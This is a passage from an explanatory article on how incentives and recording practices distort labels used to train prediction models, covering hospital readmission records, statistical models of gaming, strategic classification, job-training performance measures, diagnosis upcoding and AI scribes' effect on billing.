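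Real label errors seldom occur at the same rate for everyone. In *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) devised a statistical test of whether label noise depends on the class alone, and concluded that in real-world data it probably does not. The evidence is more direct for readmissions, because researchers have measured how r differs between hospitals, patients and years.

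Menon and colleagues found that one kind of case-dependent noise is less harmful. If a patient's label is equally likely to be wrong in either direction, and wrong less than half the time, the best yes-or-no prediction does not change, however much the error rate varies between patients. Readmission records don't meet this condition, because hospitals miss many returns and invent few. The result also holds only for a cut-off of 50%, and hospitals usually act on much lower risks. If a hospital wants to help patients whose true risk is above 20%, it should help a patient whose label has a 5% chance of being wrong when her recorded risk is above 23%, and one whose label has a 10% chance when it is above 26%. The hospital would need to know each patient's error rate to apply the right cut-off.

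*Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) proves that, for case-dependent noise in general, no method can reliably recover the best predictor from the labels alone. The proof constructs two worlds that produce the same records. In the first, a certain type of patient has a true risk of 62.5%, but a fifth of the real events go unrecorded, so the recorded risk is 50%. In the second, the true risk is 37.5%, but a fifth of the patients without an event get a false entry, so the recorded risk is also 50%. The right prediction is "yes" in the first world and "no" in the second, and collecting more records would not show which world they came from.

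The same thing happens when some returns are missed but none are falsely recorded. A recorded risk of 18% could mean a true risk of 18% if every return is recorded, 30% if three fifths are, or 90% if one fifth are. The records show only that the true risk is at least 18%.

Im and Grigas also bound the extra error that distorted labels can cause, in terms of ρ, the largest sum the two error rates can reach for any patient. In the worst case, any method makes extra errors on at least ρ/16 of patients, even with unlimited data and some cases whose true label is certain. Ordinary training, with no correction, keeps the extra error below a fixed multiple of ρ. No correction method can therefore promise to do much better than ordinary training unless the developer adds an assumption or some clean labels. The extra error from a particular set of hospital records may be smaller than in the worst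 case, but finding out requires evidence from outside the labels, such as an audit of patients' charts.

### How widely developers use the label

Readmission is a standard target for medical prediction models. Askar, Tafavvoghi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 116 studies in *Using machine learning methods to predict all-cause somatic hospitalizations in adults*. Seventy predicted readmission, 45 predicted admission and one predicted both. Of the readmission studies, 58 used a 30-day window, as Medicare does. More than half of all 116 studies used US data.

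Only 28 of the 116 studies calibrated their models, and the reviewers rightly list this among the field's weaknesses. Better calibration would not fix the label, because developers can calibrate only to the outcomes in the data. The review left out emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, so it could not show how well models predict such returns.

Researchers have also used CMS's definition outside the hospitals it was written for. *Machine learning predictions of unplanned readmissions using electronic medical records* (Havranek, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) based its outcome on the definition for 200,799 stays at eight Swiss hospitals, where the US penalty does not apply.

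Other developers count only readmissions to their own hospital, partly because hospitals typically get no notice when a former patient is admitted somewhere else, as Sheehy and colleagues note. Po, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge*. They trained a model on 19,890 discharges from a hospital in Taiwan in 2017 and tested it on 21,081 from 2018.

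The model did well by the usual measures. Its AUROC was 0.816, and its average predicted risk was 21.8%, close to the recorded rate of 20.7%. A recorded return followed 6.5% of discharges in the lowest of its four risk tiers, compared with 81.1% in the highest.

Much of that success came from returns that the hospital may have arranged. The data did not distinguish planned from unplanned returns, and one diagnosis category, for planned admissions or discharges, accounted for 62.5% of the model's total "importance", a measure of how much it relied on each input. In the test data, 74% of discharges in that category led to a return. When the researchers removed the category and retrained the model, its AUROC fell to 0.726. The general formula's f(x) was high for these patients because many probably came back for scheduled care rather than because their recovery had failed. A nurse who used the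 original scores to choose whom to visit might spend much of her time on people who already had an appointment.

The same study had a simpler labelling error, which the researchers found by auditing the raw fields and corrected during revision. Their first version counted only returns on days 15 to 30, so it reported a readmission rate of 9.7%. The correct rate was 20.8%, which means the original label had missed more than half of the returns. A calibration test could not have revealed the error, because the same wrong column would have supplied the labels for both training and testing.

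Ghosh, Khezrimotlagh and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of 30-Day All-Cause Hospital Readmissions*, predicted another visit to an emergency department within 30 days, at any hospital in their New York data. Their title and introduction refer to readmissions as CMS defines them, but CMS would not count such a visit if the patient then went home. The models did little better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.57, but comparing them with the Taiwanese model would mean comparing two different events as well as two methods.

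Returns outside the New York data counted as "no return". If the chance of a missing return depends on the patient, one model can score better than another on the records but worse on the true outcome, as the example with groups A, B and C shows. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the missing returns can't affect their main comparison, between models with few diagnosis codes and models with many, because the problem applies to all of them. That argument would hold if returns went missing at random. The researchers do warn that a model trained on administrative data could learn to underestimate the risk of marginalised groups, and they call for a fairness audit before anyone uses theirs. An audit that compared error rates between groups on the same labels would miss any bias in the labels.

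Testing a model at a new hospital doesn't solve the problem either, because r may differ there. *Development and external validation of a prediction model for 90-day readmission*, a 2026 study of patients with chronic lung and heart disease, mainly captured returns to the original hospital and could not rule out that some hospitals captured more than others. *Validation of 30-Day Pediatric Hospital Readmission Risk Prediction Models* tested a set of models at 47 other children's hospitals and found that they separated high-risk from low-risk patients less well than in the original study. The usual explanation is that the models had fitted the first hospital too closely. Differences in which returns each hospital's data include could also produce this drop, though that is less likely here because patients of children's hospitals seldom go elsewhere.

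No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a model on readmissions as CMS counts them and then tested it against all returns, including observation stays and emergency visits at any hospital, so the size of the misranking in real readmission models is unknown. Misranking is possible under the formula, and the measured differences in r show that the conditions for it exist. Researchers have the claims data to run such a test, since Sabbatini, Wadhera and their colleagues counted most of those returns years ago.

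### When the diagnosis codes changed

Distorted inputs can hurt a model as much as distorted labels, and they can do so quickly. In October 2015, US hospitals and doctors switched from the ninth version of the international diagnosis codes to the tenth, which has about five times as many codes. In *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023) trained a model on insurance claims up to the end of 2013 to predict which patients with coronary artery disease would go on to have heart failure or a stroke. The model's accuracy, measured monthly by AUROC, fell gradually at first and then sharply between October and December 2015.

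The recorded frequency of some diagnoses roughly doubled, even though the researchers had translated the old codes into the new ones with CMS's own conversion tables and kept only the first three characters of each. The patients can't have changed that much in three months. The outcome was also a recorded diagnosis, so the switch to new codes may have altered the labels as well as the inputs, and the study can't separate the two effects.

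Lee and colleagues then gave more weight to old records that resembled the new ones. This improved every model they tried, but raised a standard measure of precision by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The old records were still worth keeping, since a model trained on three months of new records alone predicted heart failure a year ahead with an AUROC of 0.58, against 0.66 for one trained on reweighted old records. Reweighting matches how often each code appears in the old and new records. It can't correct a label whose meaning has changed, because it doesn't compare the label with anything else.

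No hospital gained or lost money from the timing of the switch, and everyone knew the date in advance, so a developer can plan for it. By contrast, growth in observation stays lowers the recorded rate by a few hundredths of a point a month, and there is no clear date when the label stops meaning what it used to.

### When the label follows habits of care

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the physician Ziad Obermeyer described the general problem in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017). They used the records of emergency patients to predict who would soon have a stroke. The strongest predictors included an earlier stroke and heart disease, which made sense, but also accidental injury, sinusitis and screening for colon cancer.

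Their explanation was that a stroke enters the data only if the patient seeks care, a doctor orders a scan and someone records the diagnosis. People who see a doctor for sinusitis and attend cancer screening are more likely to complete these steps. In the formula, these inputs predict a low r(x), but the model treats them as predicting a high p(x). Some may also be medically informative, since a fall can result from an earlier, unnoticed stroke. But a hospital that used such scores to decide whom to scan would give more scans to people who already get a lot of care. It would then record more of their strokes, and the next model would be trained on those records.

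The best-known case used medical costs as the label. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examines a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The program predicted each patient's future costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. At the same level of illness, the health system spent less on Black patients than on White patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care.

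The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so it would have passed a test against its own label. But among patients with the same score, the Black patients were considerably sicker. The researchers calculated that removing this gap would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically selected for help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They could see the problem only because they also had laboratory results and diagnoses, which measured health without relying on spending.

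## How much information does a measure lose as more depends on it?

A measure loses information when the institutions that produce it respond to its use by different amounts. If every hospital improved its recorded rate by the same two points, the differences between hospitals would stay the same. But when some hospitals respond more than others, those differences reflect how much each hospital responded as well as how good it is. As more depends on the recorded rate, the responses account for more of the differences.

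### What Goodhart and Campbell observed

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that any pattern seen in statistics is liable to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) quotes this alongside the familiar rewording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Goodhart's original wording is about a relationship between two things, which in the hospital case is that hospitals with fewer recorded readmissions have fewer patients who need to come back. That relationship can stop holding even if clerks count both correctly.

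The psychologist Donald Campbell made a related observation in the same decade. He argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. These two harms can occur separately. A hospital corrupts the indicator if it records a returning patient as under observation to avoid a penalty. If it turns away a patient who needs a bed, it distorts the care that the indicator is meant to monitor.

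Goodhart's word "collapse" suggests that the information disappears, while Campbell's wording suggests that it is lost gradually. Neither observation predicts how much information will remain at a given level of pressure, which anyone who wants to use the records needs to know.

### A model with quality and gaming ability

In Frankel and Kartik's model, the agents who produce a record differ in quality and in gaming ability. Quality is what the record would show if nothing depended on it. Gaming ability covers skill, resources and willingness to manipulate. For a website, quality is its relevance to a search, and gaming ability is how much its owner can and will do to push it up the rankings. The decision-maker sees only the record and wants the decision, such as a ranking or a loan, to match quality.

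In the simplest case, with both averages set to zero, the model has two equations:

record = quality + b × gaming ability

decision = b × record

The weight b that a decision places on a record also affects how much an agent manipulates the record. If each unit added to the record improves the decision for the agent by b, the agent gains b from each unit of manipulation. When the cost of manipulation rises with the square of the amount, the agent keeps manipulating until the cost of the next unit equals b, so the total amount of manipulation is proportional to b.

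The decision misses true quality by b² × gaming ability − (1 − b) × quality. If quality and gaming ability are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, the average squared miss is

loss = (1 − b)² + b⁴

The first term is the loss from responding too little to real differences in quality, and the second is the loss from responding to manipulation. A decision-maker who ignores the record sets b to 0 and has a loss of 1.

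Suppose an analyst studies old data, from before anyone had a reason to manipulate the record. In those data the record equals quality, so a weight of 1 fits perfectly and the analyst recommends it. Once the decision-maker adopts that weight, agents manipulate the record and the loss is again 1, the same as if the decision-maker had ignored the record.

The analyst can collect new data and refit. When agents respond to a weight of b, regressing quality on the record gives a new weight of 1 / (1 + b²), which in this example is also the share of the record's variation that comes from quality. If the first weight is 1, the refitted weights are 0.50, 0.80, 0.61, 0.73 and so on, settling at 0.68. Refitting then gives the same weight, so the analyst has no reason to change it.

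However, the loss is lowest at a weight of 0.59, not 0.68. The refitting came close to 0.59 on its third round, then moved away from it because fitting to the data at that point gave a higher weight.

| Weight in use | Weight the new data recommend | Loss from the record's missing information | Loss from not using the recommended weight | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
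| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The third column is the error that would remain even if the decision-maker used the record as well as possible, and it grows steadily with the weight. The fourth column, the error from misusing the record, is zero at a weight of 0.68 and rises slowly on either side. A small cut in the weight from there therefore adds almost no error from misuse and immediately makes the record more informative. Frankel and Kartik prove that, in their model, the best weight is always below any positive weight at which refitting would settle. The decision-maker has to commit to that best weight, because the data will always seem to justify relying on the record more.

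In this example, refitting cuts the loss from 1.00 to 0.32, and commitment cuts it only slightly further, to 0.29. As gaming ability varies more, the best weight falls further below the refitted one, but never by more than about a fifth if quality and gaming ability are unrelated. The gain from commitment can be far larger if the worst performers are the best at gaming, as when sellers who buy fake reviews also cut corners on their products. Frankel and Kartik find such cases, where refitting leads to a rule barely better than ignoring the record, while the best commitment loses almost nothing.

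The results depend on gaming ability varying between agents. If it were the same for everyone, the record would be quality plus a constant, and no information would be lost at any weight. Records with a ceiling are an exception. If a test has a maximum mark and most students prepare until they reach it, the marks can't distinguish those students, even if they all prepared equally.

### Who can commit to using a record less

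A decision-maker can gain from commitment only if agents respond to that decision-maker in particular. If a large search engine gives less weight to easily manipulated parts of a web page, website owners will manipulate them less. One bank among many can't reduce the manipulation of credit records this way, because borrowers would keep managing their records for the other banks. A bank that underused the records would only make worse loans. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect competitive markets to end up at the refitted weight, and see a possible case for government intervention.

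An AI developer who trains on hospital records is usually in the bank's position. Medicare sets the stake, and hospitals won't change what they record because of a model they don't know about. The developer gains nothing by underusing the records and should fit their weight to data on the true outcome, if such data exist. The developer still bears the loss in the third column. The developer's position changes if someone starts to pay hospitals according to the model's output, because hospitals then have a reason to respond to the model.

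Medicare created the penalty to make hospitals improve, not to keep readmission records accurate. Frankel and Kartik note that a decision-maker who also wants agents to raise their results will put more weight on the measure than one who wants only accurate decisions. A payer may therefore have good reason to accept a less informative record, but that doesn't help anyone who later uses the record as a label.

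### Manipulated inputs and manipulated labels

Computer scientists study a similar problem called strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with the example of a school that learns that pupils from homes with many books do well. If the school admits pupils on that basis, parents can fill an attic with unread books.

The remedy is to allow for families' responses when setting the cut-off. Suppose that pupils from homes with more than 100 books do well, that a book costs $20 and that every family values a place at the school at $2,000. No family will spend $2,000 or more on books to get in, so none will buy 100 or more. If the school sets its cut-off at 200 books, only families that already have more than 100 will find it worthwhile to reach it. The school then admits the right pupils, but some of their parents have to buy up to 99 extra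 books just to qualify.

This works because every family faces the same costs and gains. If some families value a place at $4,000, they will buy up to 199 books to get it, and a cut-off of 200 will admit pupils whose homes started with only one. The number of books then partly reflects how much a family wants the place, as in Frankel and Kartik's model.

Hardt and colleagues also assume that the school learns from examples that record the number of books before any manipulation and correctly label whether the pupil did well. Parents manipulate only the input. Lenders are often in a similar position, because an applicant can make a credit record look better but the lender later sees whether the loan is repaid.

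With readmissions, the hospital can change the label itself. This undermines the refitting in the example above, which relied on comparing the record with true quality. A developer who has only the record can only compare it with itself, and would get a weight of 1 however distorted it was. The record might become more variable as the stakes rose, but it would also become more variable if hospitals came to differ more in true quality, so the developer can't tell how far down the table the record has moved.

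A smaller body of work covers agents who choose the label. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, describe regression models in which each agent's input is fixed and the agent decides what outcome to report. The aim is a fitting method that gives agents no reason to lie. The median is one such method in simple cases where each agent wants the estimate to be close to its own true value. An agent whose true value is above the median gains nothing by reporting a higher value, because the median stays the same, whereas a mean would rise. But a hospital wants its own recorded rate to be low whatever the truth, so this kind of protection does not apply.

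The person who writes the record may also be neither the person it describes nor the person who uses it. The economists Canice Prendergast and Robert Topel studied this case in a 1996 model, on which Frankel and Kartik built theirs. In the 1996 model, a supervisor rates workers for a firm and likes some of them more than others. If a good rating brings a small bonus, inflating it does little for a worker she likes, so she has little reason to be dishonest. If it brings a promotion, she has much more reason to inflate it. The ratings then depend more on whom she likes and less on who suits the job, so stronger incentives for the workers leave the firm with worse information about them.

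Replacing the workers does not solve this problem, because the distortion comes from the evaluator. The same is true when a hospital's own staff decide how to record a patient's return.

A third party can also help. In a related model by the economist Ian Ball, an intermediary who wants accurate decisions combines several records into a score and can give less weight to the records that are easiest to manipulate. The decision-maker sees only the score, and so cannot overuse those records as they otherwise would. Frankel and Kartik give the example of a credit score. If the length of a borrower's credit history is harder to manipulate than the share of available credit in use, the score can put relatively more weight on the history and less on the share in use.

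### When predictions change the data

Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced a broader term, performative prediction, in 2020. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the data it is supposed to predict. For a model with parameters θ, D(θ) is the data that arise once people use the model. The model's performative risk is its average error on D(θ) rather than on its training data.

This separates two goals. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest possible error on the data that results from using it, so retraining would not change it. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error on the data that would result from using that other model instead. In the example above, 0.68 is stable and 0.59 is optimal. Developers who retrain regularly are in effect looking for the stable model.

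Repeated retraining reliably converges only if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. In the example, the refitted weights converge as long as the standard deviation of gaming ability is less than twice that of quality. If it is three times as large, the weight ends up swinging between about 0.87 and 0.13. When the weight is high, manipulation makes the record nearly useless, so the next analyst recommends ignoring most of it. Agents then stop manipulating, the record looks excellent, and the analyst after that recommends trusting it again.

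Performative effects, where a prediction changes the outcome it predicts, can occur without gaming. Suppose a model correctly gives a group of heart-failure patients a 40% risk of returning to hospital. A nurse calls them all because of this prediction, and only 25% return. A developer who retrains on the new records without noting who got a call will conclude that these patients were never at high risk. The next model may then take them off the nurse's list, even though every label was accurate and the calls helped.

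### A test on job-training programmes

Courty and Marschke (2008), in *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*, proposed a test for lost information in real organisations. Because researchers can seldom observe manipulation directly, the test compares how closely a measure tracks the organisation's true goal before and after incentives are attached to it. If agents find ways to raise the measure without serving the goal, the association should weaken. In the example above, the correlation between record and quality would fall from 1 when the record carries no weight to 0.83 when its weight is 0.68.

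They applied the test to a change in how performance was measured in the US job-training programme created by the Job Training Partnership Act. The programme aimed to build skills that would raise trainees' earnings in the long run, and local agencies could win awards based on how many trainees found work and what they earned. Early on, both were measured on the day the agency formally ended a trainee's enrolment. Around 1990, officials began to replace these measures with ones taken three months later.

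Courty and Marschke's later review describes the result as "some evidence" for the hypothesis, and *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures* (Sloof and van Praag, 2015) calls the support weak. This may be because the measures had little information to lose. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith) found that the programme's short-run measures were only weakly related to its long-run effects, sometimes in the wrong direction.

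The evidence that agencies manipulated the earlier measures is much stronger. An agency had 90 days after a trainee finished training to report her employment status. It could end her enrolment at once if she had a job, or wait for her to find one and report her as unemployed only when time ran out. Courty and Marschke estimate that this raised the recorded employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3%. Each entry could be true on the day the agency chose, but choosing the day made the results look more lasting than they were. About a quarter of trainees who had a job on that day no longer had the same job three months later.

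If all agencies had gained the same 11.3 points, their rankings would not have changed. But an agency's best strategy also depended on how close it was to the standard for an award at the end of the year. Suppose the standard is 60%, and an agency has reported on 100 trainees and is delaying its reports on another 20 who have finished training but have no job.

| Employed among the 100 already reported | Best choice for the 20 held back | Recorded rate for the year |
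|---|---|---|
| 75 | Report all 20 now | 62.5% |
| 66 | Report 10 now and keep 10 for next year | 60.0% |
| 55 | Report all 20 now, since the award is already lost | 45.8% |

The agency in the middle row would have recorded 55% if it had reported every trainee. The agency in the bottom row reports its jobless trainees this year, which makes a poor result worse but keeps them out of next year's. The recorded gap between these two agencies is 14.2 points, but it would be 9.2 if all 120 trainees were counted. As this reasoning predicts, Courty and Marschke found that agencies doing either very well or badly against the standard were quicker to report trainees who finished in the last three months of the year without a job.

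The manipulation also seems to have harmed the training. Agencies were more likely to cut training short in June, the last month of the programme year, and people who trained in June gained less in earnings. Gains were also smaller at the agencies that did the most strategic reporting, although bad management might explain both.

Officials responded by changing the measures. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, describe the system's history as partly a cycle of trial and error in which local managers learned to game each new version. Measuring employment after three months made it harder to choose a date that made results look better, but some agencies apparently began to offer quick fixes, such as transport allowances, that kept people in work until the new date. Each revision also changed what "employed" meant in the data, so a model trained on data from several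 versions would learn from labels with different meanings.

Sloof and van Praag applied the same test to company executives. Many US companies, mostly in the mid-1990s, began to pay executives according to economic value added, a measure of profit after the cost of the capital used. Using difference-in-differences to account for economic conditions and for differences between companies that did and didn't choose the measure, they found that it was distorted and led to gaming. They conclude that a high correlation with the goal before a measure carries rewards can't show how well the measure will track the goal afterwards, because nobody has yet had a reason to exploit its weaknesses. This applies to any validation study.

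The test misses manipulation that raises every agency's score by the same amount, because adding a constant leaves a correlation unchanged. It can also indicate distortion where there is none. Suppose a measure equals quality plus random error, each with a variance of 1. Its correlation with quality is then 0.71. If the weakest agencies really improve and the variance of quality halves, the correlation falls to 0.58, even though no agency has manipulated its score. Anyone using the test should therefore check whether true quality has become less varied.

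### When chasing the measure improves the outcome

Frankel and Kartik treat every response to the record as manipulation. Kleinberg and Raghavan object that this ignores part of a measure's purpose, since a student who wants a higher mark can cheat but can also learn the material. They ask when an evaluator can design a scoring rule that makes useful effort the best way to raise a score.

In the classroom example, a teacher sees a test score and a homework score. Studying improves both, cheating improves only the test score, and copying answers improves only the homework score. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework score, and an hour of studying adds 2 to each. If the grade depends only on the test, cheating raises it by 3 points an hour and studying raises it by 2. If the two scores count equally, cheating or copying raises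 it by 1.5 points an hour and studying still raises it by 2. Studying raises the grade most as long as each score makes up between a third and two thirds of it.

If an hour of study adds only 1 point to each score, no weighting of the scores will get students to study, because a student can gain 1.5 points on each by spending half the hour cheating and half copying. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, no sensible rule will bring about useful effort if agents can improve their scores by switching from it to other effort, and that otherwise a simple weighted sum of the scores is enough.

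The readmission penalty resembles a grade that depends only on a test, because it depends on a single rate. Hospitals can lower that rate by making follow-up calls that prevent returns, or by placing returning patients under observation, which doesn't count as readmission. A second measure that counted every return to hospital would reward the calls but not the observation stays. Whether hospitals would then choose better care depends on what the calls cost and how many returns they prevent. The evidence that care improved is mixed for conditions other than heart attacks.

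The evaluator may also want to know about the ability to respond. A student who prepares well for a test may also prepare well for a university course. Frankel and Kartik allow for this by having the decision-maker aim for a mixture of quality and responsiveness. In the example above, once responsiveness makes up more than about 38% of the mixture, the best weight is higher than the refitted one, because stronger incentives make differences in responsiveness easier to see. For readmissions, this would apply only if patients should prefer the hospitals that responded most to the penalty. That is plausible if those hospitals responded by improving discharge planning, but not if they were just quicker to open an observation unit.

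## Do other rewarded or penalised records drift in the same way?

Other records that carry rewards or penalties drift too, and several have drifted further than readmission records. The kind of error depends on the financial incentive. Hospitals lose money for readmissions, which mainly raises the chance that a real event goes unrecorded (r in the earlier notation). Hospitals, nursing facilities and insurers earn more for patients who look sicker, so the main effect there is a higher chance that a record lists a diagnosis the patient doesn't have (f).

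### Severity levels on hospital bills

Medicare pays a hospital a fixed amount for each inpatient stay, based on the patient's diagnosis group. Most groups have two or three severity levels, and Medicare pays more for a higher level. The level depends on the secondary diagnoses the hospital lists on the bill. Other insurers often use the same groups or similar ones.

Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues (2024), in *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges*, studied 37.9 million hospital stays in five states. Between 2011 and 2019, stays coded at the highest severity level rose 41%, from 17.2 to 24.2 per 1,000 residents. To estimate how much of this rise reflected sicker patients, they used 2011 records to fit a regression for each diagnosis group, predicting the chance of a top-level code from the patient's age, sex, race, insurer, existing illnesses,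 length of stay and hospital. They then applied these regressions to later patients and estimated that, if hospitals had kept coding as they did in 2011, the rate would have risen only 13%, to 19.4.

The remaining 4.8 stays per 1,000 residents make up about two-thirds of the growth. The team linked them to $14.6 billion in payments in 2019, including $4.6 billion from Medicare. The team had to set a new base year of 2016 because hospitals had just switched to the tenth version of the diagnosis codes. It assumed that coding habits did not change between 2015 and 2016.

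The researchers call two-thirds an upper bound because bills leave out some aspects of patients' health. But their measure of existing illness also comes from recorded diagnoses, and it rose by 14% between 2011 and 2015 and by 19% between 2016 and 2019. If fuller coding caused part of that rise, the formula attributed too much of the growth to sicker patients, and the true share could exceed two-thirds.

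The American Hospital Association replied, in Axios' *Hospital billing practices won billions in extra payments, study finds* (2024), that simpler care has moved out of inpatient wards and that the study covered only five states. This selection would explain a rise in the share of inpatients who are severely ill, but not a rise in their number per 1,000 residents, which stays the same when mild cases go elsewhere. The Massachusetts Health Policy Commission (2023) found a similar trend in a sixth state. The share of discharges in the top two of four severity levels grew from 28% in 2013 to 43% in 2021, or 41% without COVID-19 cases, while other signs of severity did not keep rising.

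Paying by diagnosis group does not always raise recorded severity. In *Diagnosis-Related Group Payment Systems and Hospital Efficiency, Quality, and Coding Behavior*, Mahgoub, Aljaber and colleagues (2026) reviewed six comparative studies from four countries and rated the one by Crespin's team moderate in quality. In a Beijing study, average recorded severity fell after the payment reform, possibly because hospitals had begun to choose simpler cases.

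### Upcoding and drift

Crespin and colleagues define upcoding as systematically documenting patients at a higher severity level, whether or not that level is accurate. Federal agencies often use the word only for fraud. Under a third definition, from the research organisation RAND and quoted in *Understanding and Addressing Upcoding* (Dowd, 2025), a hospital upcodes a patient when it records her as more complex than it would if payment did not depend on complexity.

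RAND defines upcoding by the cause of an entry, whereas coding drift is any change in coding over time. Hospitals can upcode without drift if they exaggerate by the same amount every year, so Crespin's method cannot detect upcoding that was already present in 2011. A change in the coding rules can also cause drift without any upcoding.

Heart-failure billing shows how hard it is to tell whether hospitals changed their coding to follow guidance or to be paid more. By 2019, hospitals were coding at the top level an extra 27% of heart-failure stays that they would have coded lower in 2011. One code that raises the level, for a sudden worsening of long-standing diastolic heart failure, appeared on 2.7% of heart-failure stays in 2016 and 20.6% in 2019. Federal guidance issued for 2017 had told hospitals how to specify the type of heart failure. Some hospitals may have followed it simply to comply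 and others because it paid more, but their bills would look the same.

Fraud probably accounts for a minority of the growth. Crespin and colleagues attribute $4.6 billion to changed coding in Medicare in 2019 alone. They cite an estimate that Medicare's error-testing programme detected only about $650 million a year in fraudulent hospital upcoding between 2010 and 2019, though the gap would be smaller if undetected fraud were included.

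### Insurers and nursing facilities

In Medicare Advantage, the private plans now included in the readmission penalty, an insurer receives a fixed payment for each member, which rises with the member's risk score. CMS calculates that score from the member's recorded diagnoses. In traditional Medicare, doctors earn money by treating patients, so they have less reason to list illnesses they aren't treating. Researchers can therefore compare similar patients in the two systems to estimate the extra coding in Medicare Advantage. According to Dowd, MedPAC estimated that this coding cost Medicare $50 billion in 2024.

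Many of the extra diagnoses may be correct. Insurers add some through health assessments and reviews of patients' charts, and Dowd cites a finding that 36% to 47% of the risk scores from these sources had no link to greater use of care. If a member has a mild illness that doesn't need treatment, her recorded diagnosis is a correct label for whether she has the illness but a misleading sign of how much care she will need.

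CMS responds by cutting payments to all plans by 5.9%. Suppose the members of two plans are equally healthy, with a true average risk score of 1.00, but the first plan records 1.02 and the second records 1.20. After the cut, the scores are 0.96 and 1.13. Medicare now underpays the first plan by 4% and still overpays the second by 13%. A developer who rescales all risk scores by one factor makes the same mistake, because the amount of extra coding differs between plans.

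Nursing facilities provide a cleaner test because researchers can compare two records of the same patient. In 2019, Medicare began to pay skilled nursing facilities, which care for many people after a hospital stay, according to how complex their patients' illnesses were. *Too Sick to Be True?* (Amaravadi, Prusynski and colleagues, 2024) compared the diagnoses on hospital and nursing-facility claims for 5.43 million patients between 2018 and 2021. Because the new payment did not apply to hospitals, a change in the facilities' coding habits should appear only on the facilities' claims, while a real increase in illness should appear on both.

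Relative to the hospital claims, facilities' recording of diabetes with complications rose by 32%, severe anaemia by 55% and obesity by 83%. The team chose conditions they expected facilities to upcode, so these figures are probably higher than the average for all diagnoses. But hospitals also had reasons to list more illnesses in these years, and any rise in their claims would make the facilities' rise look smaller than it was. The comparison also doesn't show whether the facilities' or the hospitals' records were right. A facility that had never recorded obesity may have begun to record it correctly once doing so brought in more money.

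### Waiting times and test scores

In the 2000s, English hospitals had to meet a target for how quickly their emergency departments saw patients. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described the system in 2006 as combining targets with "an element of terror". *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) summarises their findings. Official figures showed that hospitals saw 90% of patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they were seen that quickly.

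If the patients were right, 31% waited longer than four hours, and the official figures included only about a third of these long waits. But the patients may have misjudged their waits or started counting earlier than the hospital did. Both figures also come from one period, so we can't tell from them whether the gap was smaller before the target.

The hospitals' methods match several of the five ways a recorded rate can fall. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances, outside the department, which is a form of selection. Others put stretchers in hallways and called them beds, which is reclassification. Some cancelled planned operations to bring extra staff into the emergency department. That may have shortened waits there, but the patients whose operations were cancelled were worse off, and the waiting-time record did not include them.

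School tests allow a stronger research design because students can take the test again. The economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for Chicago elementary school classrooms with unusual jumps in scores and suspicious patterns of answers. They estimated in 2003 that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4% to 5% of classrooms each year, and that cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives.

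Chicago then retested more than 100 classrooms. Scores fell sharply in those that the method had flagged, but held up in randomly chosen classrooms and in classrooms that had made large gains without suspicious answers. The retest separated false scores from good teaching, which no study of readmissions has been able to do for individual hospitals. But the method finds only cheating that leaves a statistical trace, so the estimate is a minimum.

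Altered scores can also distort the next year's labels. Thomas and Uminsky note that honest teachers may lose their jobs when pupils' scores drop back to normal in their classes. Suppose a class has a true average of 60, and a cheating teacher raises the recorded average to 75. If the next teacher is honest and brings the class up to 65, the record shows a fall of 10 points even though the class improved by 5. A model trained to predict how much teachers improve their pupils' scores would then learn from a wrong label for the honest teacher.

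### AI tools that write notes and suggest codes

Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Other tools scan a patient's record and suggest diagnoses to bill. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, cites surveys by the American Medical Association in which the share of clinicians using AI for notes or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026.

The best-designed study of how AI scribes affect billing found a small increase. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) used difference-in-differences to compare 698 doctors who adopted a scribe with 867 who did not, across 1.2 million outpatient visits at the University of California, San Francisco. It measured billing in relative value units, which Medicare uses to price doctors' services. After adopting a scribe, doctors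 billed 0.04 more units per visit (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.07), worth about $1.30 at Medicare's prices. They also saw 0.8 more patients a week. Altogether, each doctor billed an extra $3,044 a year.

The comparison accounted for visit length and how ill the patient had been over the previous year, and the two groups followed similar trends before adoption. But doctors chose whether to use the tool, and the study could not establish whether the extra units reflected more care, more accurate coding or upcoding.

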